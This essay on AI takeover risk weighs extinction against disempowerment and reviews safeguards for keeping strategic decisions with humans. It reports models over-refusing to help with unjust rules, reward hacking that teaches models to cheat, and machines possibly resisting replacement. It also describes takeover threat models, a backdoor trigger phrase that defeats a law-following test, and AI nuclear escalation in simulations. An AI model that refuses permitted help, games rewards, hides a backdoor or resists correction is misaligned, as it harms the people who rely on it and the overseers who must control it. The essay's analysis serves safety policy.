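AI models have often used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, so a war between machine-run states might well become nuclear. Most deaths would probably come after the explosions. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and could ruin harvests far from the fighting. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, climate models show temperatures dropping abruptly within weeks, with the worst cooling two to three years after the war. Researchers at the US weapons laboratory in Los Alamos dispute how severe the cooling would be.

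CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of an October lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts possible deaths from nuclear explosions in the hundreds of millions. It says environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet", though these later deaths are difficult to predict. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, from the war itself to its effects on people, and did not assess radioactive fallout.

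A catastrophe could kill nearly everyone and still be far from causing extinction. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that exist, some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

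A commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* seems more pessimistic. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that the commission ranked those two dangers highest among 17 threats to health. Benton writes that either could end "humanity as we know it", which might mean collapse rather than extinction. But *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that two of the threats have "extinction potential". The commission included famine in the effects of nuclear war and bioweapons in the malicious uses of AI.

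The case for collapse is much easier to make. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause food, water and power supplies to fail far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. Whether survivors could rebuild would depend on the knowledge, tools and farmland left. Nobody has shown that rebuilding would be impossible, so although a nuclear war could cause a terrible collapse, it is not clear that the collapse would be irreversible.

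A hostile machine might hunt down the survivors of a war. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked. This is a fair objection to the idea that people on remote islands would survive. But the machine would also have to survive the war, along with enough power stations and chip factories to keep it running, and it would still need a reason to kill everyone who was left.

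### What it would cost to keep people alive

Eight billion people need about 100 watts of food energy each, or 0.8 terawatts in total. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than 200,000 times as much. Growing food takes far more sunlight than the food contains, because crops store only a small part of the light they receive. The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres and receives roughly 3,000 terawatts, though part of the harvest feeds animals or becomes fuel. Those 3,000 terawatts are less than 2% of the sunlight reaching Earth and less than a hundred-billionth of the Sun's output. It therefore seems that machines able to use the Sun's whole output would leave people their fields.

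Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this conclusion in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap that moved with Earth would reduce their energy by about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. A fixed gap along Earth's whole orbit would reduce their energy by about one part in 23,000, equivalent to $7 million of Arnault's fortune. However small the loss, the machines would have to care about Earth to accept it.

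Yudkowsky disputes the hope that machines would stop growing once they had enough. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems, so he expects them to keep replacing easygoing ones. This is plausible, but an AI can persist with hard problems without wanting all the available sunlight.

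Christiano accepts that humans would survive only if the machines cared about them, but thinks a tiny amount of care would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. An AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and might include some concern for the species that built it. Soares agrees that an AI might care about something like humans, but expects it to replace them with a version it liked better, much as people who love nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Both think that sparing humanity would take few resources, but they disagree about what an AI would want. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, because none of those models has been in a position to choose whether to spare humanity.

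Keeping people alive would hinder the machines much more early on than later, because machine industry would start on Earth's surface, where people live and grow food. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that it would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Distant galaxies move out of reach during any delay because the universe is expanding, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the machines could ever use. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, so a billionth would be about four galaxies.

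Greenblatt lists cases in which a little care would not be enough. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss. Rival AIs might be unable to agree to slow down together. An AI might mean to protect people and never get round to it, much as large organisations neglect easy tasks that are nobody's priority. Or it might keep people alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail, so the chance that it exists and works is about 70%. One reader put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10–15%, mostly because aliens might one day offer something in exchange for humans.

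Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI at about 25%. Industrial growth accounts for about 15 percentage points, the takeover itself for about five, and AIs that actively want people dead for about four. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so expected deaths are about half of humanity. That average could mislead, because the most likely outcomes may be near the extremes. People who saw the oceans warming would fight back, and a machine strong enough to win that fight could probably kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his numbers are most useful for showing where he disagrees with others. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, for instance, Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive even a gradual loss of control for long.

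If one system controlled everything and cared about people at all, it could make them rich with almost the same resources it would need to keep them barely alive. Lasting poverty is more likely if nobody decides how well people should live. Machine-run firms might respect the law and human property while outbidding people for land and energy, or, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure that people depend on. This poverty could then lead to extinction without anyone choosing it.

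### Would comfort without power be a catastrophe?

Machines could keep everyone healthy, safe and rich without any person ever being able to overrule them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats something like this as a likely outcome. People could have almost everything that a modest share of resources can buy, but the machines would keep nearly all of the reachable universe.

If welfare is what counts, comfort without power could be the best thing that has ever happened to most people. Hardly anyone today has a noticeable influence on civilisation's direction, and few parents would give up a cure for their child's illness to gain some. Individual freedom could also survive, since people might still choose their work, their partners and their local councils. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed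 than about who controls distant galaxies, so warnings that everyone will die would mislead them if the real danger were losing the galaxies. Soares answered that he does expect people to die, and that his main concern is to make the future of the universe wonderful. He suspects that people who say they care only about their own circle would change their minds on reflection.

The case for self-government starts from the idea that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Part of the objection is practical, because the master may change his mind, or die and leave the slave to someone worse. If people could somehow be certain that the machines would stay kind, that part would disappear, but another would remain. Parents who secretly arranged their adult daughter's career, friendships and marriage would still have taken something from her, even if they did it so well that she never regretted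 any of it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that humanity would lose enormous potential if it could not direct resources towards its own ends, even if living standards never fell.

How large the loss is depends on what one counts, and evidence about AI cannot settle that. Comfort without power is far better than extinction, and perhaps better than the present, for someone who counts the lives of people now alive. The two outcomes look much closer in value if one counts everything humanity might do with billions of galaxies over billions of years. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling disempowerment existential involves a moral judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

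The economist Robin Hanson questions whether even the replacement of humans by machines would be bad. He regards advanced machines as descendants of humanity that would inherit much of its culture. He argues that our biological descendants would also hold values that shock us, as ours would have shocked people a thousand years ago, and that every generation is eventually replaced by the next. He thinks people who fear machine successors are largely afraid of change itself.

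Hanson's argument is strong against anyone who wants human values never to change. It is weaker if the machines have no experiences, because a universe of busy factories would be worth little with nobody there to enjoy anything. It also doesn't excuse killing, just as children who expect to outlive their parents have no right to kill them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that successors might carry on humanity's future, so that human extinction would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. But they would first want a definition of what has to continue.

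### Farm animals, horses and Indigenous peoples

People who doubt that the powerful treat the powerless well often point to factory farms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that farm animals suffer because they are useful, since crowding them into sheds makes meat cheap, whereas advanced machines would have no use for people and so no reason to confine them. This argument is reasonable for machines that can do everything. It is less reassuring for an earlier period when machines still needed people to repair power stations, because they could gain by working those people hard.

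Being no longer useful is a danger in itself, as the decline of horses shows. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Most of the remaining horses belong to people who like them. This supports both sides of the argument about cost, because affection has kept millions of horses alive, but only as many as their owners want.

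Indigenous peoples offer a closer comparison, because they lost control of their lands to a more powerful society and survived. The worst losses came in the first 150 years or so after Columbus reached the Americas, when disease, war and forced labour killed perhaps nine tenths of the population. Most died of disease, which conquerors like Cortés had not planned. Side effects are therefore a reason to worry even where conquerors want workers or converts.

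Native Americans have regained some authority by voting, suing and campaigning, which is a reason not to assume that a loss of power is permanent. In 2020, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that much of eastern Oklahoma was still a reservation for the purposes of criminal law. They succeeded partly because the courts and voters they dealt with were human and could come to see them as fellow citizens. Machines might never treat people that way, or might do so from the start if their training went well.

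The comparison also suggests that comfort is hard to separate from influence. Australia is one of the world's richest countries, yet its Indigenous people still die about eight years younger than other Australians. Much of that gap stems from dispossession and poverty, so it doesn't measure the effect of powerlessness alone. But Australia could easily afford to do more about it, and Indigenous people, who make up less than 4% of the population, don't have enough votes to force it to.

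## What could keep strategic decisions in human hands

People who have lost their influence depend on the goodwill of whoever gained it, so a safeguard has to be in place while people can still enforce it. It must make one of the argument's five premises false to help against a gradual loss, or block one of the steps to a seizure of power to help against a rapid one. Sharing out the machines' profits would not be enough, because it would protect people's incomes but leave machines in charge of plans and weapons. Whoever a safeguard binds must also comply with it, and others must be able to check that they do.

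### The order to launch nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Rivals can accept this limit more easily than most others because, although competition rewards those who delegate (premise 2), a government gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

The agreement isn't binding and provides for no inspections. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its launch decisions, but worries more about the systems around those decisions. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. AI in those networks could shape what a president believes during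 a crisis without the president knowing it.

Suppose only a country's president can legally order a launch. The chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning satellites raise a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. When the satellites report missiles, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%, because false alarms are a hundred times more common than attacks. If a radar with the same error rate, which fails for unrelated reasons, also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 91%.

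The country then installs AI software that merges the two sources into one picture. The software learns to interpret faint radar echoes using the satellite data, so whenever the satellites raise an alarm, it reports that the radar has detected an attack too. The president sees two confirmations and thinks an attack is 91% likely, when the true figure is still 1%. The president has six minutes to decide, and every adviser is looking at the same screen. If the president orders a launch, everyone will have obeyed the law, but the president will have misunderstood the evidence and nobody can call the missiles back.

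To repair the rule, the country could have officers read the radar without using AI or seeing the satellite alarm, then give the president the radar and satellite readings separately. Shanahan also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. Disclosure is of little use to a president who has six minutes to decide, so the president also needs more time. Weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, provide that time because the country can wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate. Shanahan warns that AI that could find submarines would take that time away.

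### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is looser than its policy that people select Maven's targets. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as ships' guns that shoot down missiles, are exempt from this review.

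A review like this can stop a badly tested weapon, but it is weak protection against competitive pressure. The Pentagon writes the rule and decides whether it has complied, and it would be most likely to waive the review in a war where speed matters. The directive also doesn't bind other countries.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could help keep strategic decisions in human hands. Before a UN review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 50 states called for negotiations on binding rules, with 25 days of talks in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls.

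The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an accord. If they reach one, it may not be legally binding.

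States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They did this for landmines in the 1990s, after talks under that convention failed to produce a ban. More than 160 countries eventually joined the landmine treaty, but Russia, China and the United States never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept its mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same strain, and the strain could be greater because a fast drone swarm might give its owner a much larger advantage than mines do.

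### Why missiles are easier to inspect than software

Even if every military power signed a treaty on autonomous weapons, each would want to know whether the others were complying. The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve this problem for missiles. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose range was 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases. Because crews kept the missiles in sealed canisters, American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

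An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the two gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used this difference to tell the missiles apart. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors took neutron readings outside each canister and compared them with the earlier ones. If they differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings showed.

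The random check made cheating risky even if the instruments failed. Suppose one of nine canisters at a base held a banned missile that the detector had missed. The chance of finding it would be 11% in one visit and 69% over ten. This works because missiles are large, stay roughly where their owners put them, and take time and heavy equipment to replace.

A treaty requiring human approval before drones fire would be hard to verify, because an autonomous drone may be physically identical to one that waits for approval. Inspectors could watch a hundred drones request permission to fire, and that night the army could remove the requirement with a software update. Counting the drones or opening them up would not reveal the difference. Studying the software would help more, but it might also teach a rival how to defeat the drone. Fujimoto and Benz point out that even inspectors with full access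 would have no method that experts would accept as proof of how an advanced model will behave. A government might also sign in good faith and then break the treaty by accident because its own AI disobeyed.

The ban on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. The 1972 convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of verification on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the many peaceful uses of the same equipment. All of these conditions also apply to AI, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory.

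Inspectors might do better to look for the physical things AI needs. Fujimoto and Benz propose research into monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely tied to danger in military systems than in general ones, though nobody has tested this. A treaty could also limit the number of armed drones, or require human crews to control their fuel and ammunition. Such limits would leave the software unchecked but make a sudden victory by machines harder, and satellites could detect at least some violations.

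### Machines that obey the law before their commander

Governments could also require AI systems to refuse illegal orders, so that a leader could not escape refusals by replacing soldiers and officials with machines. This would restore part of what people lose under premise 3. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contrasts "law-following" AI with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their user and break the law whenever that serves the user's interests. A henchman may still obey most laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, because getting caught would hurt the boss.

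O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. The US Congress could refuse to fund government AI unless the agency first proved, by a specified test, that the system follows the law. They want the test before deployment because later penalties do little in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits and nobody can usefully punish a machine. The longer version of the proposal, *Law-Following AI* (2025), gives priority to core criminal and constitutional law rather than demanding perfect obedience to every law, and it would sometimes allow an agent to take an action that might turn out to be illegal.

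A secret instruction could defeat the test. Suppose a leader's engineers train a model to drop its legal limits when it reads a five-word phrase, with each word taken from a list of 10,000. An examiner who tried a million phrases a second would need about three million years to try all 10²⁰ of them. Examiners would therefore have to inspect the training process, or the inside of the model, as well as its answers.

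Current models also follow the laws of war unevenly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with three models of that time, and all three targeted civilian objects. *WARBENCH* (2026) scores models on legal compliance across 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 92%, while a small model built to run on local devices scored 31%. The low score is worrying because a drone that loses its radio link can use only the model it carries, which will often be small.

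A model can also be too obedient. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 versions of various models to help people get around rules that did not deserve compliance, such as unjust rules or those imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They usually discussed the reasons that undermined the rule, but often still declined to help. The experiment did not test how a machine would treat orders to enforce a rule, but it suggests that training a police robot to respect rules will not, by itself, teach it to reject the decrees of someone who has seized power.

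Many laws depend on what a person intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts can't simply apply the concept of intent to a machine, and that laws written for people may not cover acts that become harmful only when billions of agents perform them. Legislators could write new laws, but machines that obey the law would still not protect people from a government that lawfully takes away their influence.

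### Agreed limits on capability

The measures described so far restrict what machines may do. Another approach is to delay building the machines described in premise 1 until people know how to control them. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a series of "common limits". None would build a model beyond the first limit until researchers reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

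Pachocki's main measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. On the usual scale, 0.7 means the model gives the correct token a probability of 50% on average. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting models to gain further transformative abilities between 0.7 and 0.68. The average probability rises by only about one percentage point over that range, so small measurement differences matter a great deal.

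Anthropic's models, for example, already split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 140. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, they score 0.7 and 0.56 per token, so the second seems to have passed the limit long ago. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead and using the same test passages.

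Even with that fix, a limit on loss would have other problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes the loss of Anthropic's own models. But loss describes only the first stage of training. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding successful attempts. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That push could do harm, because rewards for high scores also teach models to cheat.

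Kaplan's objections are a good reason not to rely on loss alone. Pachocki did not propose that either, since his limits would also use "other measurements". Loss still seems a better measure than the computing power used in training. California's safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that were the most capable of their time, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which relays a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) likewise prefers perplexity, because much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently.

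Only a handful of companies would need to comply with a limit on AI training at first, but that would have to include all of them, even those in China. Outsiders could check compliance only if companies let them test unreleased models, since a company could train a model past the limit and keep it for its own research.

A law could compel unwilling companies to cooperate. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer's report on the bill in December, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it that month, they would not have begun until mid-2028. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 18 months would bring about as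 much progress as three years did at the old rate. The bill could still be worth passing, especially if progress slows, but it may take effect too late for the rapid scenarios that motivate it, and it would not bind foreign companies.

Neither proposal addresses the gradual route directly, since ministries and armies could go on handing decisions to the models they already have.

### Deterrence by sabotage

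A government might threaten to sabotage the most dangerous AI projects of a rival that refuses to accept limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes such a standoff and calls it "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. That expectation would deter every country from trying. The threat targets premise 2 by removing the reward for racing ahead, and it doesn't require rivals to trust each other.

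Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to punish an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government that sabotages rival AI projects has to act before the danger is visible. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and spies correctly identify 90% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the ordinary projects. They would flag about 14 projects, of which nine or ten would be innocent. A government that sabotaged all of them would mostly be attacking work such as medical research and office software, and its victims might retaliate. But if it waited until it was certain, it might act too late to stop a real bid.

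More efficient training makes dangerous projects harder to detect by satellite, because they may need fewer chips and less electricity. The threat might still deter the largest and most obvious projects. It would not stop a country from slowly giving its own AI systems control of its economy, since its rivals might be glad to let that happen.

### Keeping people able to take decisions back

Premise 4 is the easiest for a country to undermine on its own, by keeping people able to take decisions back. The country would first have to notice that people were losing control of decisions. One possible measure is the share of major decisions that AI makes, which Kulveit and colleagues want to track in companies. Fujimoto and Benz think that tracking trends over time might reveal a loss of control in armies before the worst effects arrive.

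The share of major decisions made by software is easy to manipulate. If software makes eight of a ministry's ten major decisions, the share is 80%. The ministry could reclassify 90 minor choices as major, let officials make them, and report 8%. The share also doesn't show whether officials still have effective control of the decisions that software makes.

Tests of what people can still do are harder to fake. Planted errors could show whether officers really check Maven's targets, and they would work for the energy plan too. An outside auditor might slip ten serious faults into draft plans over a year and require officials to find at least nine. A team that catches 90% of faults on average would pass about three times in four, while one that catches half would pass only about once in a hundred. The auditor could also have the ministry plan one region for a month without AI.

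Laws could then reserve certain powers for people. A government might require that ministers set the aims of the energy plan, that officials be able to replace the software, and that the previous plan stay in force if the minister rejects a new one. Otherwise, rejecting a plan might leave the country without one, and the minister would have little choice but to approve it. Company boards could keep similar powers to decide what the firm is for and which AI systems run it, with a tested way to change supplier.

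These powers need people who know how to use them. To keep 200 planners able to work without AI when 15% leave each year, the ministry must train 30 new ones annually. At $200,000 per planner, the group would cost $40 million a year, less than a thousandth of a $50 billion national electricity bill. Spending that much would barely affect a country's ability to compete. Keeping the same reserve would be a far greater disadvantage in work where people slow down every decision, such as air defence.

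The tests would not make officials use their powers well. A ministry might pass every test and still approve whatever the software proposed, because the proposals were good or because voters liked low prices. But a later government could change course. This protection would fail if the machines resisted being replaced, so it can only supplement work on alignment.

### When restraint hands power to others

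The most serious objection to nearly all of these measures is that an army or company that restrains itself may lose to one that doesn't. The less careful side or its machines would then make the strategic decisions, so restraint would have caused the outcome it was meant to prevent. Agreements are also risky, because a country that opens its forces to inspection may reveal weaknesses that its enemy can use.

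The INF Treaty shows that rivals can sometimes escape this problem. The Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles in the 1970s. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while supporting talks to limit both sides' missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Each side therefore had something to give up and a reason to want the other's missiles gone. Neither risked its survival by agreeing, since the treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. Only two countries had to agree, and inspectors could have detected serious cheating before it changed the balance of power. By the end of May 1991, both had eliminated all the missiles they had declared.

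The treaty failed when some of these conditions disappeared. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit.

A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions meets most of the conditions. Few countries have to agree to it, and none gives up much. Compliance is hard to inspect, but a country that cheated would gain little and would endanger itself. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might even insist on human control of each other's forces, since they may trust the other side's machines less than its people. A ban on autonomous drones meets almost none of the conditions, because many countries and companies can build the drones and an army could break the ban overnight with a software update. Limits on the most capable models fall somewhere in between. Only a few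 companies can build such models now, but as efficiency improves, more will be able to, and they will need less equipment, which will leave inspectors less to find.

The history of the INF Treaty is also discouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty soon. NATO had to begin deploying its own missiles before it got an agreement, and the treaty was signed eight years after NATO decided to deploy them. Governments that copied this approach would build the systems they hoped to ban to have something to trade, and would keep delegating decisions to those systems during the negotiations.
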